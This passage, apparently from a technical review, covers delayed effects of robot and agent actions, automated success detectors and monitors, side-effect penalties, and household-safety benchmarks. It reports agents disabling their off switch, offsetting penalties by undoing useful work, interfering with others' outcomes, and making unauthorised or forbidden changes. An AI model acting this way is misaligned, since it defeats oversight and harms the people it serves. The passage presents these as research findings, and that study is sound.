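If someone has set the duration to two hours when the insulin really acts for four, the program counts only 2 units as pending and gives 1.5. The extra unit eventually takes the reading down to about 4, close to the level at which low blood sugar becomes a danger. If the setting is eight hours, the program counts 3.5 units and gives none, and the reading settles at 7. For insulin, overestimating the delay is the safer error here. (Real systems use curves rather than an even rate, and the duration differs between people.)

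The count also misses anything the system doesn't know about, such as a dose that the person injected with a pen. Food is another pending effect, and a program that tracks only its own doses leaves it out. A table of everyday delays in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) lists the sugar and starch still in the gut, which will raise the reading while the insulin lowers it.

A hard limit helps protect against all these errors. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave language models in the beer game a fixed budget that their orders could not exceed. The budget was especially effective at preventing panic orders when stock ran out. The dosing robot's pump could similarly be capped at 120 ml in any 20 minutes, whatever the controller requests. The cap would reduce the damage from a bad estimate of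 the delay, though it wouldn't make the controller better at estimating it.

### Remembering the check

When a result comes late, somebody has to remember to come back and check it. Psychologists call the ability to remember such intentions prospective memory. It is unreliable when people are busy with something else, as they usually are while waiting for a late result.

On 1 February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles airport told a small commuter plane to wait on a runway. After dealing with other traffic, including an aircraft that had dropped off the radio frequency, the controller cleared a USAir jet to land on the same runway while the commuter plane was still there. The collision killed 35 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the tower's management, whose procedures had no adequate backup for a controller's lapse.

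Experiments with people suggest that such a backup should give a reminder when action is needed. In a 2009 laboratory study, Dodhia and Dismukes interrupted people who were working through sets of questions. Many went on to the next set instead of returning to the unfinished one, but a reminder helped. In a 2011 air traffic control simulation by Loft and colleagues, participants had to remember to treat certain aircraft differently. A note on the display reduced errors if it flashed when one of these aircraft needed attention, but a note that was always displayed was no better than having none.

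A computer's timer doesn't get distracted, but a robot can still lose track of a check. If the only record is in the text that a language model is working from, it disappears when the software restarts or shortens that text to make room. The agent therefore needs a list of pending effects in permanent storage, and a timer that calls it when an entry is due. At half past six, the kitchen robot's list might look like this:

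| Action | Expected change | Due | Check | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00, started chiller with soup | Core below 5 °C | 20:00 | Average of several probe readings | Head cook |
| 18:20, switched off electric burner | Surface below 50 °C | 18:50 | Infrared thermometer | Closing cook |
| 18:25, ordered 10 kg of carrots | Carrots at back door | 07:00 | Weigh the delivery | Morning robot |

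The robot should write each entry before it acts. If it crashes between starting the chiller and making a note, the restarted software will have no record that soup is cooling. Writing first can leave an entry for an action that never happened, but that is easier to deal with. After a restart, the robot treats every open entry as an action that may have happened and checks the device before repeating it.

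An entry should stay open until someone records the result of the check, even if the check is overdue. In a handover, the robot should stay responsible for the entry until the next person or machine accepts it, because a cook who has gone home, for example, may not see the robot's message.

It also helps to record the conditions that must hold in the meantime, such as the chiller door staying shut. The planner that Liang and colleagues built stores these conditions and the probability of the effect when they hold. If someone opens the door at seven, the robot can revise the entry at once.

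If several agents can affect the same thing, they need a shared list of actions that haven't taken effect yet. Sterman thinks the trouble is that many firms order for the same market without knowing what the others have on the way, and he doubts that real managers forget their own orders. Similarly, two dosing robots would each add 100 ml to the same tank even if each kept a perfect list of its own doses.

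### Choices while the outcome is unknown

Until the check is due, the agent has several options besides waiting:

| Choice | Conditions that favour it | Acid example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The effect isn't due and the delay does little harm | The first 10 minutes |
| Take another reading | Another instrument can show the effect, or the device's action, sooner | Weigh the acid bottle |
| Make a small trial action | The response is uncertain and a small action is harmless | Add 10 ml first and time it |
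| Hold in a safe state | The process could do damage in the meantime | Keep the tank's outlet shut |
| Undo | The reverse action is quick, and harmless if the first action failed | Seldom suitable |
| Repeat | The first action clearly failed, or a second would do no harm | Only if the bottle weighs the same as before |
| Ask | Someone else has information or authority that the robot lacks, and can answer in time | Ask whether anyone else has dosed the tank |

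The robot can both keep the outlet shut and weigh the acid bottle. Keeping the outlet shut has little downside and makes it safe to wait. Weighing the bottle takes seconds and shows whether any acid left it, which the robot needs to know before it doses again. The weight doesn't show whether the acid has neutralised the water.

A small trial is most useful before the full action. If the robot has already added 100 ml, a 10 ml test dose will take just as long to show an effect, and that effect will be mixed up with the first dose's. A trial at the start takes 10 minutes but reveals the delay, which makes later decisions easier.

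Undoing an action can also be risky. If a robot adds alkali to cancel out acid that never reached the tank, it makes the water worse. The reverse action may also leave part of the effect in place. In Sterman's example, the coils of an electric range keep heating the pot after the cook switches off the burner.

An agent that doesn't wait long enough for results tends to repeat actions too often. Suppose a robot doses 100 tanks and 95 of the doses work, but no effect has appeared in any tank after two minutes. The robot can't yet tell which doses failed, so if it repeats them all, it fixes five tanks and spoils the other 95.

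### Actions that are safe to repeat

Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Such an action can be repeated without harm even if the first attempt worked. "Set the thermostat to 4 °C" is idempotent, but repeating "lower the thermostat by 2 °C" lowers the setting a second time. Closing a valve is also safe to repeat, unless the robot does it by pressing a button that alternately opens and closes the valve, because a second press would reopen it. In general, a command that names the final state is safer to repeat than one that names a change.

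The command still has to describe a state that the device can reach and verify by itself. "Add acid until the water is neutral" describes a final state, but with a 10-minute delay it produces the 500 ml overdose. Other commands have a hidden second effect. For example, pressing start again might leave the chiller running but reset its two-hour timer, which would delay its "cycle complete" message.

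A command that was safe to repeat at first can also become unsafe to repeat later. If a cook has turned the thermostat down to 2 °C since the robot's first command, repeating "set to 4 °C" will undo the cook's change. The robot should check whether anything has changed since its first attempt before it repeats a command late.

Engineers can make some commands safe to repeat by numbering them. The robot sends "dose 17: add 100 ml", and the pump records the number of each command it carries out. If the pump's reply gets lost and the robot sends dose 17 again, the pump finds the number in its record and reports that it has already delivered the acid, instead of delivering it again. This matters most where software retries automatically after a missing reply, since no one may notice the second request.

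Numbering the commands doesn't show how much acid was delivered if the pump loses power partway through. The pump may have delivered 60 ml of a 100 ml dose and recorded nothing. Carrying out a repeated command would then bring the total to 160 ml, and ignoring it would leave the tank 40 ml short. The robot has to weigh the bottle to work out how much acid has gone, then send a new command for the rest of the dose.

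## Judging the outcome with an automated success detector

When a check on the soup falls due, a few lines of code can judge whether the action worked by comparing the temperature with 5 °C. A folded towel or a cable pushed into a clip has no such number to check. Outside a simulator, there is usually no hand-written checker for these tasks, and people can't watch every attempt, so engineers often use a success detector to judge the outcome.

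Some detectors are judges, which examine a recording of the finished attempt together with the instruction and can work with any robot that has a suitable camera. Others are monitors, which read the internal signals of the robot's policy (the network that chooses its movements) while it runs. They work only with the policy they were built for, but they can raise an alarm before the attempt is over.

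### Asking a model about a recording

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a yes-or-no question about a video, an approach they called SuccessVQA. They gave a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, a short clip and a question such as whether the robot had inserted a gear. They trained the model on recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. A robot's attempt counted as a success only if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last, so the robot got no credit for a gear that was already in place.

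Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent judge of this kind, which works as follows:

1. A program takes ten evenly spaced images from the main camera's recording, and the last image from any other cameras.
2. The model receives the images in order, with the instruction and a rule that the task must be complete by the end. A dropped object or an unfinished attempt counts as failure.
3. The model doesn't write an explanation. It computes one score for the answer "true" and another for "false".
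4. The program turns the two scores into a probability of success, and accepts the attempt if this is at least 0.5.

Leaving out two tiny correction terms, the last step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_true − z_false)/T)),

where the z's are the scores and T is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. Chen set T to 0.9 using separate recordings. If "true" scores 3 and "false" scores 1, the probability of success is about 90%. A verdict takes a quarter of a second on one graphics processor, and a thousand verdicts cost about $0.19 in computing time, so a robot's owner could easily afford to judge every attempt.

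### Monitoring the policy while it runs

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models. The monitor calculates two scores each time the model plans its next sequence of movements.

One score measures how unfamiliar the situation is. Before the robot starts work, the researchers run the policy on its training data and record the activity just before the network's final layer. They compute the mean μ and the covariance Σ of this activity, separately for each position in the planned sequence. During a run, the monitor measures how far the current activity f is from the mean:

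d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The covariance makes a deviation count for more if the activity rarely varied in that direction during training. The score is the largest value across all positions in the sequence.

The other score measures whether the policy keeps changing its plan. The unused end of the last sequence covers the same moments as the start of the new one. If the old plan had the gripper at 30 cm at one of those moments and the new one has it at 24 cm, the plans differ by 6 cm. The monitor averages these differences and divides them by the arm's speed, because a small difference matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result over time, since a single change of plan is normal. An alarm goes off if either score reaches its threshold.

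Failed runs are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so the researchers set the thresholds from successful runs alone. The method is called conformal prediction, and in its standard form it works like this:

1. Record n successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, α.
3. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

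Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and an α of 0.05. This puts the threshold at position 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, rounded up to 20, which is the highest of the 20 peaks. If a new successful run is like the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks highest and sets off a false alarm is therefore 1 in 21, or 4.8%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

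The calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't show how many failures the monitor will catch. One unusual run can also set the threshold for all later runs, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that such an outlier can cause many missed failures. In one real-world task, the combined monitor caught only 33% of failures, with no false alarms. In another, involving a drawer, it caught 69% but also raised an alarm in 33% of successful runs. Using two scores roughly doubles the permitted rate of false alarms, but only to about 10%. That rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs, and any one set can give a higher or lower rate.

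Other monitors use different signals. SAFE learns from a policy's internal activity in both successful and failed runs. FIPER needs no failed runs, and combines how unfamiliar the camera images are with how much the policy's possible actions vary. VLA-FAIL adds only 1% to 2% to the policy's computing time, which is less than methods that sample many possible actions.

This kind of monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops too early or carries out the wrong instruction, because its activity looks normal and its plans agree with each other. It also can't detect faults outside the robot, such as a failed compressor in the chiller.

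### How often judges are right

Many developers test a success detector only on recordings like those they built it with. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) instead tests 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. The attempts include 1,176 failures, about three-quarters of which were not staged. Each detector received the instruction and recording for each attempt, and the researchers compared its verdict with the source's own label.

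The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real successes accepted and the share of real failures rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. Plain accuracy can be very misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to analyse robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored nearly as well. On 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successes, it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

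The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B was close behind at 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. How well they did depended heavily on the recordings:

| Recordings | Best score of any detector |
|---|---|
| Staged grasping and placement errors | 0.95 |
| Picking, placing and pushing objects on a table | 0.84 |
| Stacking, inserting and folding with low-cost arms | 0.78 |
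| Varied skills by remotely controlled arms | 0.71 |
| Contact-rich assembly | 0.60 |

In the assembly recordings, success often depends on whether two parts have made contact, which may be visible in only a few dozen pixels. Bedi's camera detector did well at peg insertion, but that was in a clean simulation with a clear view of the peg. Some FailBench sources also include force or sound recordings, but the detectors didn't receive them, so the test doesn't show how much those signals would help.

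All five models trained specifically to detect failures scored below the general models they were built from, although the difference was negligible for two. One of the five, Guardian, did better than its starting model on the two sources its developers had used, but on the other eleven it scored 0.60 against the starting model's 0.64. It seems to have learned more about the particular recordings it was trained on than about failure.

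Combining detectors helped only slightly. The three strongest often made different mistakes, but their majority vote scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. The vote scored only 0.55 on assembly, and it cost about three times as much as using a single detector.

### Doubtful cases and close-ups

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning to find out why it made mistakes. When the images were ambiguous, Gemma tended to label the attempt a success. In one case, its reasoning left open whether a toy was in a drawer or just at its mouth, but it still labeled the attempt a success. It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. In another recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but according to Gemma's reasoning, it was clearly visible inside.

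These examples come from an informal reading of one model's errors, and the researchers don't claim statistical support for the pattern. At least one detector, RoboFAC-7B, doesn't follow it. But the pattern matters if it is common among the stronger models, because a judge is most needed for the recordings that leave the most doubt.

Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. This is evidence against the idea that Gemma failed because it reasoned too little. It doesn't prove that extra reasoning is useless, since difficult cases may lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

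Cropping the images, which removes distractions, worked better. Gemini received four frames and the instruction, and marked the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. It then judged the attempt again from images cropped to that region. This raised its mean score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 right ones wrong. The score rose by 11 points on one set of simulated recordings, where the object that mattered was small and the view was wide, but fell by 4 or 5 points on two other sources. On assembly, where cropping can't show contact that the camera didn't capture, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

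### Why one judge can score 95%

RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts that Chen had kept out of its training. This is compatible with FailBench's 0.77, because all 268 attempts used one type of robot, the low-cost SO-101 arm. Its training included 1,388 other attempts from the same collection, some of them recorded in the same physical setting. Chen also tested it on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were absent from its robot training:

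| Model | Familiar robot type | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model, same images | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four images | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, four images | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, four images | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The extra training added 7 points on the familiar robot and nothing elsewhere. But it can't be the whole explanation, because general models also scored above 90% on the same 268 attempts, so these recordings were evidently easier to judge. On the 80 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev had never trained on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.3%, compared with RoboJev's 92.5%.

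FailBench includes 300 attempts from the same collection, and no detector scored above 0.78 on them. FailBench tested older models and kept only attempts by the policy that succeeded most often, whose failures may be harder to spot. The two tests used different selections of recordings, so comparing them doesn't show whether the age of the models or the choice of policy matters more.

Both tests are also easier than everyday use because they leave out unclear outcomes, which a robot at work can't avoid. Chen had one person label 200 videos from the robotics community, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135.

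### Failures during long household tasks

Most of these recordings show short jobs at a table. *FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer household tasks, such as putting groceries in the fridge. The simulated agent might drop an object, fail to grasp it, or look for it in the wrong place. A model received the goal, a list of earlier actions and four images of the latest step, and had to determine whether anything unexpected had happened. About half the cases contained a failure.

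The best image-based models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, were correct about 71% of the time. On average, the models detected only 35% of failures, though one small model detected 0.2% and another reported a failure in nearly every case. Language models given an accurate written description of the scene instead of images did little better, reaching 74% at most, so sharper cameras alone would probably not solve the problem.

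In the household test, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 46% of failures with extended reasoning on and 23% with it off. But reasoning also raised false alarms on normal cases from about 7% to 26%, so overall accuracy increased only from 58% to 60%. With reasoning on, the model reported failures more often but was only slightly better at telling them from normal steps.

### From balanced accuracy to failed tasks

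An overseer needs to know how many accepted tasks have actually failed, and balanced accuracy alone doesn't give that number. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and 800 succeed. Its detector accepts 92% of the successes and rejects 62% of the failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (The split is invented for this example, since many splits give the same score.)

The detector accepts 812 tasks, of which 736 succeeded and 76, or about 9%, failed. Without a detector, the failure rate would be 20%, so the detector is useful, but it still misses 38% of all failures. It also rejects 64 tasks that succeeded, about a third of its 188 rejections.

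With the same detector, these figures change a great deal with the robot's success rate:

| Real successes per 1,000 tasks | Accepted tasks | Of these, failed | Rejected tasks | Of these, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 650 | 190 (29%) | 350 | 40 (11%) |
| 800 | 812 | 76 (9%) | 188 | 64 (34%) |
| 950 | 893 | 19 (2%) | 107 | 76 (71%) |

When the robot rarely fails, nearly all the tasks the detector accepts have succeeded, even though it misses 38% of failures. Most of its alarms are also false. If the robot starts failing more often, perhaps because someone has moved it to a new kitchen, a larger share of the accepted tasks will be failures, even if the detector hasn't changed.

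A detector that gives a probability lets the overseer choose a stricter cut-off. If a false success is nine times as bad as a false failure, the overseer should accept an attempt only when the probability of success is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, but this rule depends on the probabilities being accurate. On the familiar robot type, RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average. On other robots the difference was about 15 points, and the probabilities were often too low, so a cut-off of 0.9 would reject many successful attempts.

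Chen therefore suggests choosing the cut-off with labelled examples from the place where the detector will work. This takes a lot of examples. A sample of 100 tasks from the robot with 800 successes in 1,000 tasks contains only about 20 failures. If the detector's true rate of catching failures is 62%, the rate measured from those 20 could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. Collecting extra failures for the test makes sense, but the overseer then has to use the robot's ordinary success rate, not the test's, to estimate how many accepted tasks have failed.

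### Why false successes do more damage

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a robot acts on a detector's mistakes. In their simulation, a planning model gave short commands to a vision-language-action model, and a detector decided when each command was complete. To make the detector as accurate as possible, the researchers gave it simulator data on which objects were touching.

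On long tasks, the robot succeeded 57% of the time with the detector, 52% when control returned to the planner every eight seconds, and 44% when the planner predicted how long each command would take. The last figure is further evidence against relying on a forecast without checking the outcome.

The researchers then corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the detector's verdicts, introducing false successes in one set of trials and false failures in another. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes sharply reduced the robot's performance, while false failures had a moderate effect.

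This is probably because a false success ends the command and the planner moves on. If the cup isn't on the saucer, a command to carry the saucer away won't move the cup. After a false failure, the robot continues with the same command and the detector checks again. If each check has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a finished command, the chance of three wrong rejections in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Repeated checks make a false success more likely, because a single wrong acceptance ends an unfinished command. With a 30% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in three checks is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

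This calculation assumes the errors are independent, as they were in the experiment. Hu and colleagues point out that a real detector may make the same mistake at every check. If a hand blocks the camera's view of the cup, for example, the robot could stay stuck on a finished command until its time runs out.

False failures are also more harmful when an action is unsafe to repeat. If the detector wrongly reports that a pour failed, a dosing robot may add another 100 ml of acid unless it weighs the bottle first.

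### Effects outside the recording

Judges usually receive images from the whole attempt, but most of these tests score the state at the end. The earlier images still help, since RoboJev did clearly worse on unfamiliar robots when it received only the final ones. The correct answer doesn't depend on what happens after the recording stops. A stack counts as a success even if it falls a minute later, and an attempt to boil water counts as a failure if the water needs another minute. In FailBench's recordings of a robot moving items between bins, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts, and some of those attempts might have succeeded with more time.

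Some scoring rules are partial exceptions because they widen the period that counts, though only within the recording. For 144 of FailBench's recordings, a mistake at any point makes the attempt a failure, even if the robot corrects it. The household test includes questions about events during a task, many of which the agent can recover from. Du and colleagues stopped counting a gear as inserted if the robot took it out again. In their simulated household, however, one successful clip was enough for the whole episode to pass, whatever came later.

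A detector can still assess a late effect if it has a late recording, such as an image of the probe's display after two hours. After one minute, the only correct answer to whether the robot has chilled the soup is that it's too early to tell. Hu and colleagues let their detector answer "uncertain" as well as yes and no, and a kitchen's detector needs the same option so that it doesn't have to guess.

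## Finding side effects, including late ones

At eight o'clock the probe in the soup reads 4 °C, and every check on the intended effect passes. But the hot pot also warmed a tray of raw chicken on the same shelf for an hour. The cook's outcome statement includes protecting the desserts on the shelf above, but nobody thought of the chicken. By eight the chicken is cold again, so it looks just as it did at six.

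Side effects are harder to check than the intended effect, partly because nobody can list them all in advance. The pot could warm the chicken, drip on the floor, block a fan or leave another cook without a pot. Often nobody is watching the place where the damage happens. Some damage appears only after the task is closed, for example if the chicken makes a customer ill two days later.

Finding side effects is easier in office software, where a program can record every change an agent makes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and a program flagged any others, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also included a change that the user hadn't authorised. The figure was 4.1% without the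 deliberately ambiguous requests, for which any change counted as a violation until the model had asked a question. A kitchen has no such record, because the chicken can get warm without any command that refers to it.

### Comparing the world with a baseline

Some researchers have tried to define side effects without listing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the world with a baseline, which is the state it would be in if the agent had left it alone. The agent earns a reward for its task and pays a penalty for the difference:

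total reward = task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures the difference and β sets how much it counts. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large. But it will walk around a vase instead of through it, because the shortcut would save little time.

There are three common choices of baseline:

| Baseline | State for comparison | Weakness |
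|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The kitchen at six o'clock | It blames the robot for other people's changes |
| Inaction | The kitchen now, if the robot had done nothing since six | It can reward the robot for undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The kitchen now, if the robot had done nothing at its last step | It misses damage that comes later |

The starting-state baseline can even lead an agent to prevent other people's changes. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent only had to reach a certain square. Eaten sushi can't be restored, so the agent took the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. The researchers call this interference. The agent didn't interfere under either of the inaction baselines, because the customer eats the sushi in those too.

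### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The penalty also needs a way to measure difference. If it simply counted changes, moving a vase would cost as much as breaking it. Relative reachability instead measures how many states of the world the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where π is a way of acting, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance events. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count less. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. The penalty is then

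d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the current state, b is the baseline, S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is how many there are. The sum covers every state y in S, and taking the maximum with 0 ignores states that have become easier to reach.

Suppose a vase can stand in any of four places or lie broken, which makes five states, and γ is 1. An agent with a whole vase can reach all five. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 4/5 = 0.8. Two such vases have 25 possible states. Breaking one puts 20 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.8, and breaking both puts 24 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.96. Breaking the second vase adds only 0.16, but that is better than a simpler measure based on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, which adds nothing for the second vase because breaking the first already brings the maximum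 penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each i is one of the other goals, which the researchers call auxiliary. Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent then maximises

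R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is now the reward for the actual task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale is Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅), the total that the agent could collect for the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

Suppose a robot carrying soup can take a short route, which earns a reward of 1 but knocks over a tray of glasses. The auxiliary goals are laying the tables, washing the carrots and keeping the floor clear. After doing nothing, the robot could earn 10 for each goal. After knocking over the tray, it could earn 2, 10 and 6, so the penalty is 8 + 0 + 4 = 12. With λ = 1, the short route is worth 1 − 12/30 = 0.6, so a longer route that earns 0.9 and disturbs nothing is better.

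Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, and in their small simulated grids as few as five were enough. They take this as evidence that actions that interfere with one goal tend to interfere with many others.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage actions such as an agent disabling its off switch, which lets it pursue every goal better. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing any change also discourages improvements.

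### A vase that breaks later

Krakovna and colleagues use a vase on a conveyor belt to show how the stepwise baseline misses late damage. Suppose the agent moves the vase from a table to the belt at step 1 and then does nothing. At step 3 the vase falls off the end and breaks.

| Step | Actual state | Stepwise baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole, on the belt | Whole, on the table | Position only |
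| 2 | Whole, further along | Whole, further along | None |
| 3 | Broken | Broken | None |

The baseline at step 3 is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The vase was already on the belt and would have broken anyway, so the agent receives no penalty.

The remedy is for the agent to simulate the future at step 1, assuming it does nothing from then on. It runs the simulation once from the actual state, where the vase is on the belt and breaks two steps later, and once from the baseline, where the vase stays whole on the table. The agent therefore receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt, while it can still choose not to.

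To compare the two simulations, the agent adds up the value of the states in each:

RV = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V_k is the value of the state k steps into the simulation. Here it is 1 while the agent could still have a whole vase and 0 once the vase has broken. The factor 1 − γ gives a vase that never breaks a total value of exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, the vase on the belt has a total value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so moving it there lowers its total value by 0.81.

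This penalty is γ², and the penalty for damage after n steps would be γⁿ, so late damage still counts, but for less. If a step is one minute and γ is 0.996, damage after two hours keeps 62% of its weight, but an illness two days later keeps only about 0.001%. A kitchen robot would therefore receive almost no penalty for making a customer ill. Its designers would need a γ much closer to 1 or a separate rule about food.

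Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated doing nothing only up to the ninth step, so they would miss any side effect that appeared later. Another version of their agent had no model of the world and compared only the next step. It failed a test in which it should have let itself be switched off. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it at once seemed to make hardly any difference. Similarly, just after putting the hot pot beside the chicken, the robot could still rescue the chicken a minute later, so a one-step comparison shows little harm even if the robot never rescues it.

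### Offsetting

With the plain inaction baseline, the agent still receives a penalty when the vase breaks, because in that baseline it never put the vase on the belt. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's job is to prevent damage. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the vase was already on the belt, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The vase broke in the baseline, so the agent received a penalty for as long as the vase stayed whole. With some versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

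This is called offsetting. A kitchen robot could do the same by chilling the soup, collecting its reward, and then leaving the chiller door open until the soup was as warm as if the robot had never chilled it. The stepwise baseline removed this behaviour from the vase test because it penalised the agent only once for each action, so the agent gained nothing by reversing it.

But people often want a robot to undo what it did. A robot that turns on a stove to cook should turn it off afterwards. With the stepwise baseline, the stove is already on by then, so turning it off doesn't cancel the earlier penalty for turning it on. If the penalty covers any change, turning the stove off may add another penalty. The designer has to require the robot to turn it off separately, through the task's reward or a written rule.

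### Objections to general penalties

The agent needs a good model of the world to simulate doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one and computed reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid. They suggest using a representative set of states instead. That would reduce the computation, but a robot whose model leaves out heat passing from the pot to the chicken would still predict no difference. Experience could improve the model, but only for effects that somebody has measured.

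Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with that baseline, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

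The other main objection is that harm depends on what people value. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues reply that an agent can protect the right goal without knowing it, because so many goals depend on the same things. This is convincing for a broken machine, which is useless for almost any purpose, but less so for the chicken, which the robot can carry, weigh and pack as easily as before. The risk to a customer has changed, but a penalty based on the robot's own abilities may hardly reflect it.

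Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the idea from grids to language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and make the agent more cautious after each harmful outcome. They tested this on programming tasks and text games. The adjustment depends on learning soon whether an action did harm, so it would come too late for a customer who falls ill two days later.

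### Household-safety tests

Tests of household robots mostly use written lists of hazards instead of a general penalty. In *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models control a simulated robot in 161 scenarios with 388 hazards. For about a quarter of the hazards, the robot has to take a precaution before a risky step, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. If the robot wipes the plate afterwards, the final scene looks fine, so the test also checks the order of the steps. For the rest, the robot has to remove the hazard afterwards, for example by turning off the stove.

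With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks it attempted, but only 33.8% safely. When it had to identify the risks before planning, it completed 53.8%, and the share completed safely didn't change. When the prompt listed the test's safety conditions, the share completed safely doubled to 67.5%, and GPT-4o met 91% of the conditions that applied. This is good evidence for writing down safety conditions before the robot starts, though it doesn't show how a model would handle hazards that nobody listed.

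A later test had similar results with newer models. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on hazards that come from where objects are, such as moving something while another object is resting on it. Seven models completed 52% to 73% of these tasks, but only 16% to 40% safely. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both measures, but it broke a safety condition in about 45% of the tasks it completed.

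These tests reveal less about late effects. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), IS-Bench checks its end-of-task conditions only once, in the final state, so it can detect a stove left burning but not a fire that starts later. *SPOC* (2026) requires a robot to close the refrigerator after putting food away, which avoids the need to simulate the food going bad. Checking the door is a sensible shortcut because it gives an immediate answer, but it wouldn't help with the chicken, which got warm behind a closed door.

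*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, including two in which the hazard keeps developing after the agent stops. In one, an overheating pan sets off a smoke alarm and will catch fire 170 seconds later unless someone turns off the stove. An agent that declares the job finished while the pan is still heating fails once the pan ignites. The best of six models scored 61.9% across all the tasks.

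The models in this test more often did too much than too little. Of 122 failed runs, 42 included a forbidden intervention, such as turning off the stove while a resident was cooking, and 16 lacked a required one. Three of the models nearly always shut off the stove or the water before looking at any images. The other three looked first and typically acted 17 to 25 seconds after the alarm, which would still leave more than two minutes before the pan caught fire. The simulation pauses while a model computes, but adding the recorded computing time changed the outcome of only one run.

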